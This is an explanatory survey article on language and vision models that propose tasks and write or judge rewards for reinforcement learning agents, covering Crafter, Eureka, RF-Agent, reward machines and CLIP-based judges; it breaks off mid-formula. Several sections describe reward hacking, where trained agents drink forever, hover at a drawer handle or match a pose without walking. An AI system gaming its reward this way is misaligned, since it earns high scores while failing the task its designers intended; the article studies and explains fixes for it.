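# Language models that set goals and rewards for reinforcement learning agents

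## How a language model fits into reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to act by trial and error. The agent tries something, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns larger rewards. For most of the field's history, an engineer wrote the reward formula by hand for each task. Since about 2023, researchers have given parts of this job to foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, such as language models or models that also read images and video. The foundation model suggests what the agent should learn next, supplies the reward for learning it, or does both, while the agent still learns through practice.

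### States, actions, rewards and goals

The video game Crafter illustrates the terms. Hafner introduced it in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) as a two-dimensional simplification of Minecraft. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights zombies. The game's *state* $s$ at any moment consists of the map, the creatures on it, and the player's health and inventory. The agent picks an *action* $a$ and the game moves to a new state $s'$. The *action space* is the set of actions available to the agent. Crafter has 17: four moves, a general-purpose "do", sleeping, doing nothing, and a separate command for each object the player can place and each tool the player can make. A robot's action space might consist of torques at its joints.

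A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ and in practice a neural network. After each step the agent receives a *reward* $R(s, a, s')$. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the *return*, which adds up all the rewards still to come and shrinks each one according to how far off it lies:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

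The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received 200 steps from now adds only about 0.13 to the return, which is one reason long tasks are hard to learn.

An agent with a single fixed reward learns a single task. For agents that should learn many tasks, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a *goal* as a pair $g = (z_g, R_g)$. The compact representation $z_g$ identifies the current goal for the policy, for example as a numerical encoding of the words "make a stone pickaxe". The function $R_g$ measures progress towards that goal. The reward becomes $R(s, a, s' \mid g)$ and the policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. This *goal-conditioned policy* is one network that can pursue many goals because it takes the current goal as an input. Giving such an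 agent a new task means writing a new pair, and a language model can produce both parts, $z_g$ as a phrase and $R_g$ as code.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

The simplest reward is *sparse*. In the human-designed baselines of *RDA* (2026), the sparse version is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. A *dense* reward gives the agent feedback during the task. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of the standard reward for a simulated walking robot, which combines a bonus for staying upright, a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for effort.

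Each kind has its own trouble. A sparse reward can match the task exactly, but an untrained agent that never stumbles on success receives zero every time and has nothing to learn from. A dense reward gives the agent something to climb, but every added term is somebody's guess about how to do the task, and the agent will optimise the guess. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central difficulty of the field and writes the designer's problem as

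$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy produced by training in environment $M$ under reward $R$, and $F$ scores that policy on the task the designer cares about. In experiments $F$ is usually a *ground-truth metric*, a success measure that people wrote into the simulator or benchmark. The work is slow because $F$ scores a trained policy, so the designer learns how good a reward is only after a whole training run.

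In practice, people guess at a reward function, train an agent with it, look at the result and guess again. In 2023 Booth, Knox and colleagues reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour each with a toy problem. An agent on a small grid has 200 steps and must spend as few of them hungry as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. For 53% of them, the behaviour that maximised the reward was not what the task called for.

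One participant's reward function shows how easily this happens. It gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and 1 for neither. The ranking looks reasonable, but the best policy under it is to stand at the water and drink forever. That earns 0.3 at every step, whereas a trip to the food eventually leads to thirst and a walk back at −1 per step. Booth and colleagues attribute most of the errors to scoring each situation on its own, when the algorithm maximises a sum. The sparse reward would have worked here with any of the available algorithms, yet 97% of participants added shaping. Most of them were students working under time pressure on a single toy problem, so the 53% may overstate how often a team with months to work gets it wrong. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still describes reward design as expert trial and error.

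The drinking agent is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. Even careful benchmark designers write rewards that can be hacked. A popular set of tests for simulated humanoids includes hand-written rewards for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that a script that hops facing backwards and another that rocks in place earn about as much as trained policies that score above 75%. A better search for rewards would not have exposed this problem, because the benchmark's own measure was faulty.

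### The loop

Most systems that use a foundation model run a similar loop: propose a task, supply a reward for it, train the learner, test the result, and update the archive. The *proposer* is the foundation model when it suggests tasks, the *learner* is the agent whose policy trains on them, and the *archive* stores the tasks or skills the system has accepted so far. If a person has already set the task, the loop starts at the reward and repeats until the reward is good enough.

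*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) uses "make a stone pickaxe" as its worked example, and this section follows the same task. In Crafter, making a stone pickaxe requires a nearby table and both wood and stone in the inventory. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, which requires wood and a table. Suppose the archive already holds the skills for these earlier steps.

The proposer receives the current archive, the game's source code and a record of failed proposals. From these it can infer that a stone pickaxe is attainable and that nothing in the archive covers it yet. The model then writes a *reward program*, code that computes the reward from the state of the environment. The main part of this program is a single check that gives the reward when `agent.inventory.stone_pickaxe >= 1` is true. The program also lists what the learner needs beforehand and which archived skill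 supplies each item. Another call to the model screens the candidates for correct code, feasibility and novelty, and keeps at most two.

Then a copy of the learner trains on the whole archive with the new task added. This step runs the policy and the reward code many millions of times but does not use the foundation model.

The system tests the new task by comparing the learner's success rate on it at the start and end of that training. The change is the *learning progress*, and Bornemann and colleagues require a gain of at least 0.05, or five percentage points. Tasks far beyond the learner fail the test because the success rate stays at zero, and tasks it has already mastered fail because the rate stays near its maximum. A task that passes is *learnable*, meaning that the learner cannot yet do it reliably but improves with practice. The pickaxe task goes into the archive, and mining iron,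 which takes a stone pickaxe, becomes a sensible next proposal. A failed task goes into the record that the proposer reads in the next round.

A foundation model can do nearly every step of this process except the training. It can propose goals, write the reward, screen the candidates, and revise a reward that produced bad behaviour. It can also replace the reward program with a *judge*, a model that scores or compares the learner's behaviour. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to use foundation models to find reusable skills. They can measure how closely behaviour matches a text, give feedback, write rewards as code, or model the policy directly, which replaces the learner.

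Computing time is a practical reason not to query the language model at every move. To rerun an older method that does so, Bornemann and colleagues spent nine days computing the model's answers in advance for one grid-world game.

### Crafter and Craftax as test worlds

Crafter has 22 achievements, from collecting a sapling to collecting a diamond, and pays +1 the first time the player unlocks each one in an episode, with small adjustments for health lost and regained. Because the achievements depend on one another, they show how far an agent can get through a chain of tasks. Making a stone pickaxe is roughly in the middle. Human experts made one in 78% of their games. Of the three standard algorithms that Hafner trained with the game's reward, the best made one in 0.2% of episodes and the other two in 0.0%.

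Those agents had only a million steps to learn in, however, and that limit mattered a great deal. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the game so that all training runs on a graphics processor. Its Craftax-Classic version keeps Crafter's rules almost unchanged and runs about 250 times faster. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 90% of the maximum reward after a billion steps, which took 51 minutes on one processor. More training solved much of what had looked like an exploration problem, at least for an agent rewarded for each achievement.

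The same team therefore built a harder game, Craftax, with nine floors of dungeons and caves, 43 actions and 65 achievements. In late 2025, *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reported that the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward, so a good score on Craftax is much harder to reach than a good score on Craftax-Classic. In early trials, every achievement earned +1, and agents died soon after entering the dungeons and learned to stay out of them. Matthews and colleagues had to change the rewards to 1, 3, 5 or 8 points, depending on the achievement, to make the descent worth the risk.

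### What came before language models

The first alternative to hand-written rewards was to reward the agent for curiosity. In random network distillation, one network trains to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The first network's error is large on unfamiliar observations, and the agent receives that error as reward. A related method rewards the agent where its model of the world predicts badly. Hafner tested curiosity in Crafter with the game's reward switched off. On a combined score for all 22 achievements, random network distillation reached 2.0%, compared with 1.6% for random key-pressing and 50.5% for human experts. Its success rate at making a stone pickaxe was 0.0%. The small step budget partly explains these results, since agents trained with the game's reward also did poorly. But curiosity methods still made little progress on the full Craftax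 with a billion steps.

A second line of work had agents learn separate skills without being given a task. Methods such as DIAYN and DADS maximise the mutual information between a skill and the states it visits, which makes the skills easy to tell apart. Meier and Mujika, in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, point out that an agent can do this by varying a few dimensions of the state and ignoring the rest, so earlier researchers had picked the relevant dimensions by hand. Their method repeatedly trains a network to reward states just beyond those the current policy reaches. It taught a simulated cheetah to do front flips and a simulated humanoid to hop on one leg. Colas and colleagues describe a broader family, *autotelic* agents, which generate their own goals and learn to master them. These agents are rewarded for what they can bring about, rather than for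 encountering what they fail to predict, as in curiosity-based methods.

Novelty alone doesn't tell an agent which goals are worth pursuing. Television static and leaves moving on a tree are endlessly novel. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) argue in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that most novelty in a large environment is useless, and that an agent can keep exploring it indefinitely. Even an agent that looks for novelty in descriptions of the world rather than in raw images may end up trying every possible arrangement of the furniture. People explore with the help of common sense, such as assuming that keys open doors and ladders are for climbing, and they explore much less effectively when a game removes those cues. Du and colleagues wanted goals that are diverse, sensible (chopping a tree rather than drinking it) and suited to the situation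 (chopping a tree only if one is in view). Earlier autotelic agents, which set their own goals, mostly relied on engineers to define the possible goals and write the rewards for them. A language model can help suggest goals because its training text includes many descriptions of what people do with objects such as trees.

Researchers disagree about where the language model belongs in the reinforcement learning loop. Some have it write the reward as code and revise the code after each training run, as Eureka does. Others have it judge the learner's behaviour, because they think many tasks are easier to recognise than to program. Some want it to choose the tasks, as Du's team did with ELLM. Others would build each new skill on skills already in the archive, so that the learner only has to master the last step. The most radical proposal drops the separate learner and has the foundation model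 act directly.

These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether a generated reward measures the intended task or only something that tends to accompany it. The second is whether a system can stay *open-ended*, meaning that it keeps producing tasks that are new and still learnable. The third is how much of a design must be rebuilt when the action space changes, for example from game commands to joint torques.

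## The case for writing rewards as code

Supporters of reward code propose that a person state the task in words, a language model write a reward program for it, and a learning algorithm train a policy on that program. The program is a short piece of Python, so an engineer can read it and see exactly what it rewards. Running it takes almost no compute, even over many millions of training steps. If the agent finds a loophole, a person or the language model can change the line responsible, and the agent can train again.

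### From instructions to reward terms

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) gave an early version of this argument. People tell a robot to stand up, not to apply 15 newton-metres to its hip motor. Language models have the same bias, because their training text contains many descriptions of motion and very few low-level motor commands. Like an instruction, a reward describes an outcome, so translating an instruction into a reward should be easier than translating it into torques.

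Their system used rewards of a fixed form:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each term $r_i$ measures how far some quantity is from a target $\psi_i$. For a robot's body height $h$, the term is $h - \psi$. The function $n_i$ turns the gap into a penalty, and $w_i$ sets how much that penalty counts. Engineers wrote the terms in advance, and GPT-4 chose among them and filled in the targets and weights. It did this in two calls, first completing an English template describing the motion and then turning that description into reward settings.

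The system used a planner instead of reinforcement learning. At every control step, the planner searched for the motor commands that would earn the most reward over the next few moments. Users could therefore watch the robot in real time and correct it, and four successive instructions got a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the model called ready-made movement commands. When GPT-4 wrote the drawer-opening reward without the English description, it often rewarded an open drawer but not bringing the hand to the handle.

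Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the fixed menu made their method more stable but less flexible. It could not express a reward that changes over time, and each new type of robot body needed a new template. *Text2Reward* (2023), by Tianbao Xie and colleagues, instead had the model write dense rewards as free-form Python for a reinforcement learning agent. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting policies matched or beat policies trained on expert-written rewards, in both success rate and speed of learning. People could also describe what had gone wrong and have the model revise the code. However, *DrS* (2024), which learns rewards from training tasks, points out that *Text2Reward* assumes access to the task's source code and to a pool of example instructions paired with reward code.

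### How Eureka searches for a reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses neither the examples nor the menu. It automates the cycle that most reward designers go through by hand, in which they guess a reward, train an agent with it and guess again.

1. The prompt gives GPT-4 the task description and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations. The code shows which variables exist, such as `fingertip_pos` for the positions of a robot hand's fingertips. The prompt leaves out any existing reward and asks the model to return each component of its reward separately, along with the total.
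2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another. Some will crash, but all 16 rarely do. If half of all programs crashed, the chance of getting no working program would be about 1 in 65,000.
3. Each working program trains its own policy from scratch, once.
4. The benchmark's ground-truth metric scores the policies, and Eureka keeps the program behind the best one.
5. A script summarises that program's training run as text. It lists the value of every reward component and of the metric at regular checkpoints, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. Ma and colleagues call this *reward reflection*.
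6. GPT-4 receives the winning program and its summary, and writes 16 new programs.

Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 training runs, for a total of 400 runs. They then used the best reward to train five new policies for the final score. The prompt keeps only the latest winning reward and its summary to save space, so GPT-4 has no record of earlier attempts.

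The summary is included because the metric shows how well a policy did but not why. The prompt includes advice on interpreting the summary. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If a component barely changes during training, the learner is failing to optimise it, and the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, the model should scale it down.

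In one published example, a simulated humanoid learned to run using a reward with one component for speed and another for keeping the torso high. Over training, the speed component rose from about 1 to 204, while the posture component stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 wrote that the posture component was having little effect, then rescaled both and added a penalty for wasted energy. A human engineer might have made the same edit after looking at those numbers. The humanoid's score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

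### What the search achieved

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator and 20 from Dexterity, a benchmark in which a pair of robotic hands throws objects, opens bottles and stacks blocks. They compared its rewards with those written by the benchmarks' designers. Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, a total of 24 out of 29 (83%). In the abstract, 83% is the share of tasks on which Eureka "outperforms" human experts, so that figure appears to include ties. The average improvement was 52%, with very large wins capped so that a few of them would not dominate the average.

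The comparison put Eureka at a disadvantage in one respect, because the learning algorithm used settings that engineers had tuned for the human-written rewards. But Eureka also had 400 training runs to select rewards using the same metric that decided the final score, while the human-written rewards were not improved through a similar search during the experiment.

Ma and colleagues' ablations, which removed one part of the system at a time, help explain why it worked. Without the component summaries, the average score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest drops on the harder, higher-dimensional tasks. Sampling 32 first drafts did worse than two rounds of 16, so revising drafts helped more than sampling more of them. Eureka scored lower with the weaker GPT-3.5 but still matched or beat the human rewards on most Isaac tasks. Ma and colleagues also built a version of Language to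 Rewards for these benchmarks, using terms from the human rewards where possible. It scored lower than Eureka did after just one round, when both had sampled the same number of rewards.

Eureka can also start from a human-written reward. In one Dexterity task, the hands must pour from a kettle into a bucket, and the designers' reward led to success 11% of the time. Eureka used that reward as its first draft and raised the success rate to 91%. Ma and colleagues suspect that people usually know which variables matter for a task but are worse at combining them into a reward. If that is right, a person and a model that revises the code complement each other. Eureka became a common baseline for later systems, including *RDA*, and a follow-up called DrEureka applied the approach to physical robots.

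### Keeping the failed attempts

After each round of training, Eureka keeps one reward program out of 16 and discards the rest, including any that scored badly but contained a good idea. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps every program in a tree. Each node holds a reward program, the idea behind it, its score and a summary of its training, and each child node is a revision of its parent.

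The system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, to decide which node to revise next. Starting at the root, it moves repeatedly to the child with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + \sigma(v)\right).$$

$Q$ reflects the score of the program and its best descendants, so the opening fraction favours branches that have done well. $N$ counts visits, and the square root favours branches that the search has visited less often. The last term, $\sigma(v)$, scales the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. Gao and colleagues added it because early rewards on hard tasks often all score near zero, so $Q$ cannot distinguish them. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks during the search, which shifts effort from exploring to refining.

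Once the search has picked a node, the model revises that node's reward program by following one of several instructions. The instruction may be to change the program's structure, change only its numbers, borrow components from high-scoring programs elsewhere in the tree, reason about the sequence of edits that led to this node, or write a program unlike those on other branches.

Gao and colleagues gave Eureka and RF-Agent the same budget of 80 reward programs on seven Isaac tasks. They normalised the scores so that 0 matches training directly on the ground-truth metric and 1 matches the human reward. Opening a cabinet drawer has an outsized effect on the averages because the human reward scores 0.11 on that task and the metric alone scores 0.04, so each additional 0.07 adds one point to the normalised score. Recomputing the averages from the published task scores without the drawer task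 gives rather different results.

| Average normalised score | Eureka | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all seven tasks | 0.63 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o mini, without the drawer | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o, all seven tasks | 2.00 | 2.68 |
| GPT-4o, without the drawer | 1.19 | 1.34 |

RF-Agent leads in every row, but the lead is small with the stronger model and no drawer. The better search seems to help most when the model writing the code is weak. A model that writes better first drafts would plausibly need less searching, but two models, both from 2024, are weak evidence for a trend.

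On harder two-handed tasks, Gao and colleagues used only the small model and allowed 512 programs. RF-Agent matched or slightly beat the human rewards on the tasks where those rewards already worked well. Eureka got less than half the human success rate on some of these tasks, including stacking blocks and opening a bottle. The search still takes a lot of compute because every new node requires a full training run.

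### A drawer that stays shut

A made-up reward for the drawer task shows how one of these programs can go wrong. It gives the agent up to 1 point per step for having its hand at the handle, and 10 points for opening the drawer, which ends the episode. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, and for simplicity, we assume the hand reaches the handle on the first step.

An agent that hovers at the handle for the whole episode earns 200. An agent that opens the drawer at step 50 earns 60, which is 50 for its time at the handle plus the bonus of 10. Opening the drawer gives up 150 steps of reward for a bonus of 10, so the best policy under this reward is never to open it. Hovering still wins with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, where it is worth about 87 and opening at step 50 is worth about 46. The grid-world reward had the same fault, since it made standing at the water and drinking the best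 policy.

A summary in the style of Eureka makes the problem easy to spot. These invented figures are averages per episode at five points in training.

| | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle reward | 12 | 95 | 160 | 188 | 197 |
| Opening bonus | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Success rate | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Episode length | 200 | 196 | 197 | 199 | 200 |

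The final success rate of zero doesn't show whether the agent ever found the drawer, but the other rows do. The agent reaches the handle reliably and opens the drawer a few times early on, then stops opening it as the handle reward climbs. A model or a person reading this table should suspect the balance between the two rewards.

One fix is to reward opening the drawer much more. Eureka did this in a drawer reward that Ma and colleagues published. Its two terms for keeping the hand and fingers near the handle add at most 2 per step in total. Another term adds $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open. At 0.39, which counts as success, that term is about 2,400, so an agent that hovers at a closed drawer gets very little by comparison. The reward scored about 12 times the human one on the normalised scale. It works because the opening term happens to be large enough relative to the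 other two, and a new task would need new numbers.

*Potential-based shaping* avoids the balancing act by paying for progress towards the handle and not for being there. The designer picks a function $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, that is higher in more promising states. The reward program then adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the basic task reward at every step. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these additions collapses, because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

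$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the program sets $\Phi$ to zero when the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so it can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding a term of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the environment and the basic reward. They also proved a converse result, that for any shaping term that lacks this form, there is some environment and basic reward in which every policy that is optimal with the shaping is suboptimal without it.

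In the drawer task, suppose the basic reward is 10 for opening the drawer, and $\Phi$ is 1 at the handle and 0 far from it or after the episode ends. Without discounting, the agent earns 1 for reaching the handle, earns nothing for staying there, and loses the 1 when the episode ends. It now gets a total of 0 for hovering and 10 for opening the drawer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each step of hovering reduces the total reward by 0.01. The agent still gets a hint about where to put its hand, which was the purpose of the original handle reward.

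The theorem concerns which policies are optimal, and a learner may still fail to find one. Shaping also preserves any mistake in the designer's basic reward, such as rewarding the agent for touching the drawer instead of opening it. Eureka's prompt doesn't tell the language model to write rewards in this form, so the only part of its design that rules out a hovering reward is the metric that scores the trained policies.

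### Rewards with a memory

Some rewards should depend on what has already happened. An agent that needs a key should get a reward for picking it up, but not again at every step it carries the key. A *reward machine* handles this by tracking the agent's stage in the task, such as "looking for the key" or "carrying the key", and attaching a reward to each move between stages. Formally, it has a set of stages $U$, a transition rule $\delta(u, \sigma)$ that gives the next stage when event $\sigma$ happens in stage $u$, and a labelling function that detects events in the environment's state.

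Engineers used to build these machines by hand. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote the diagram, the Python code that detects the events, and a short instruction for each stage. One copy of the model drafted these and another criticised them, over several rounds. Along with its observation, the policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction. Because "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar encodings, practice at one helps with the other. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks completed a new task that combined familiar steps, without further training.

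The machine for a key-and-door task gives a reward of 0.1 for picking up the key and subtracts 0.1 for dropping it, so an agent can't build up a large reward by repeating the two. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give a more general condition. If no loop through the stages has a positive total reward, and the final reward exceeds anything an agent could collect without finishing, then a policy that is optimal for the machine is also optimal for the original task. The hovering reward violates both parts of this condition, since it gives 1 for each trip around a loop and up to 200 for never finishing. Giving and subtracting equal rewards is a rough version of potential-based shaping. With discounting, the later loss of 0.1 counts slightly less than the earlier gain, and the factor $\gamma$ in the shaping formula corrects for this difference.

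These machines made long tasks learnable. On three grid-world puzzles with keys, doors and obstacles, agents using them reached near-perfect scores. Agents with only the sparse reward or a curiosity bonus made no progress, and neither did a language model choosing the actions itself. In a Minecraft-like 3D world, an agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while the same algorithm without the machine made almost no progress. The experiments used three random seeds each and didn't include a good hand-written dense reward as a baseline, so they show only that the generated structure works better than no structure.

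Creus Castanyer and colleagues also recorded where people had to step in. The diamond task required no human help. In one puzzle, the model had overlooked the possibility of dropping the key, and in another its rewards were too sparse until a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the first rewards led agents to grasp an object and then hold it without moving it to its target, which is the drawer problem in a real experiment. A person fixed this by changing the sizes of the rewards but not the events that triggered them.

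### What has to be in place

Code can reward an outcome only if it has access to data about that outcome. In a simulator, a variable such as `cabinet_dof_pos` gives the exact position of a drawer, and every system described here relies on variables or event detectors of that kind. Physical robots have no such variable. When Yu and colleagues moved to a real arm, they ran an object detector on camera images, picked out the matching points in the depth data and fitted a box around them to recover positions that the simulator had supplied directly.

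Searching over rewards also requires a fast simulator. Even with Isaac Gym, which can speed up policy learning by as much as a thousandfold, each Eureka search occupied a machine with eight high-end graphics processors for up to a day. Many tasks have no simulator. *A-LAMP* (Je-Gal, Yi and Lee, 2025) used GPT-4o to write both the environment and the reward from a plain description. On wireless scheduling, all 20 attempts produced a correct formulation of the problem and code that ran, but only 45% led to a policy that completed the task. The success rate was also 45% for drone deliveries, and 30% for managing stock in a shop.

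Finally, Eureka depends on a good metric, because it uses the metric to select the best reward function in every round. For the running humanoid, the metric is forward speed. Ma and colleagues ran a separate version in which a person watched the humanoid and described in everyday language what to change, replacing the automatic summary. They then showed 20 people videos of the two results. A large majority preferred the gait that came from the human comments, although it was slower and so scored worse on the metric. The automatic search had no information about what the viewers disliked in the faster gait.

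## The case for having a model judge the agent's behaviour

Supporters of model judges think that in many tasks, such as choosing between Eureka's two running gaits, people can recognise a good result but can't write it down as a condition on variables. They therefore think a model should watch the agent and score what it does.

Folding a cloth is a typical case. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *RL-VLM-F* that a reward program would have to track many separate points on the fabric, and that the relevant points change from one fold to the next. However, a photograph is usually enough to tell whether the cloth is folded properly.

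The environment's internal variables are often unavailable, as in most commercial games and on physical robots. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) partly gets around this in its tests by using checks that look for particular words on the screen, such as those in a pop-up message. But a person has to write each check, and the checks can detect only outcomes that show up in on-screen text, pixel colours or the agent's own key presses.

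Supporters also argue that judging is easier than doing, which is the guiding principle of *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023). A judge sees what happened, not the commands that caused it, so it doesn't need to understand the action space. Gemini, Google's family of foundation models, mostly fails to play commercial games without special training, yet the SIMA Team could use it to score another agent's play.

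### Matching an image to a sentence

The simplest judge measures how well a picture fits a description. CLIP, a model from 2021, consists of two neural networks that turn text and images into vectors of the same length. Training on captioned images brings the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the match directly as a reward. For a task description $l$ and a camera image $o$, the reward is

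$$R(o) = \frac{\text{CLIP}_L(l)\cdot \text{CLIP}_I(o)}{\|\text{CLIP}_L(l)\|\,\|\text{CLIP}_I(o)\|}.$$

An engineer writes one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and CLIP can then score every frame. The score is the cosine of the angle between the sentence's vector and the frame's vector, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when they point the same way.

An image vector also encodes things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the background. To reduce their influence, Rocamonde and colleagues tried adding a second sentence that describes the scene in its default state, such as "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the vectors for the goal, the default description and the current image, each scaled to length 1. The line $L$ through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ represents the change from default to goal, and the adjusted reward is

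$$R(o) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\big\|^2.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain cosine, because $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\|^2 = 1 - \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ for vectors of length 1. With $\alpha = 1$, only the image's position along the line counts. Most values in between gave rewards that agreed better with the correct reward than either extreme did, probably because the line leaves out some relevant information.

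With the plain cosine, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses from one sentence each, including kneeling, the lotus position and the splits. A member of the team watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it. The success rate was 100% for those five poses, 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for crossed arms and standing on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may prevent it from balancing on one leg.

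The results depended heavily on how realistic the images looked. The success rate for kneeling was 36% with the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% once the camera angle was also improved. The size of the judge mattered even more. The humanoid learned to kneel every time with the largest public CLIP model as judge, but never with any of three smaller ones. Yet agreement between CLIP's rewards and human labels improved smoothly with model size. Apparently, a judge can improve steadily with no effect on the agent until it crosses a threshold at which the agent learns the task.

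Later researchers found this kind of reward too crude for finer work. *Preference VLM* (2025) computes the reward along an expert's demonstration of a manipulation task, where it should rise steadily, but it only partly reflects the expert's progress. The method therefore fine-tunes the judge with human feedback. In *FOUNDER*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) turned the task description into a goal state inside a learned model of the environment. They tried rewarding the agent for the cosine similarity between its current state and the goal, and found that agents often hacked this reward, especially in tasks that involved moving around. A simulated two-legged walker got a normalised score of 1.02 for standing but only 0.19 for walking. One plausible reason is that a single goal state can capture a pose but not a motion, so an agent can match it without going anywhere.

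The FOUNDER team replaced the similarity with a prediction of how many steps away the goal is:

$$r(z_t, z_g) = -D(z_t, z_g).$$

Here $z_t$ is the current state, $z_g$ is the goal state, and $D$ is a network trained on recordings of earlier behaviour. The correct answer for two states from the same recording is the number of steps between them as a fraction of the recording's length, and for states from different recordings it is 1, the maximum. The walker's score for walking rose to 0.94, and the average over all tasks rose from 0.52 to 0.81.

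### Learning a reward from comparisons

A model can also compare two moments and pick the better one, without giving either a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into a reward. A small network $r_\phi$ assigns a number to every observation, and the probability that observation $o_1$ beats $o_2$ is

$$P_\phi(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)} + e^{r_\phi(o_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\phi(o_1) - r_\phi(o_2))}}.$$

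Training adjusts the network to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\phi(o_{\text{preferred}} \succ o_{\text{other}})\big].$$

Suppose the network rates $o_1$ two points above $o_2$, which implies an 88% chance that the judge prefers $o_1$. If the judge does, the loss is about 0.13 and the network barely changes. If the judge prefers $o_2$, the loss is about 2.13 and training moves the two ratings closer together. Over many comparisons, the judge's occasional mistakes tend to cancel out, but consistent ones do not.

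The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the comparisons can't determine where zero lies. If you added 5 to every reward, the rewards would fit the comparisons equally well. This does no harm if every episode has the same length. But if success ends the episode, adding a large positive constant gives the agent a reason to delay success, as in the example of the drawer that stays shut.

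#### Motif: comparing messages in NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues tried this method in NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that generates new levels for every playthrough. On 10% to 20% of its screens, the game shows a short text message such as "The door opens." The team collected messages that an existing agent encountered while playing at various stages of its training. They then asked the language model Llama 2 to choose the message in each pair that was the better sign, or neither. For pairs where it chose neither, they added a term to the loss that pushes the two messages' rewards towards each other.

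The language model did all its work before the agent started training. After that, the small reward network scored each message $m$, and the agent received

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}\big[r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon\big]\cdot\frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^\beta},$$

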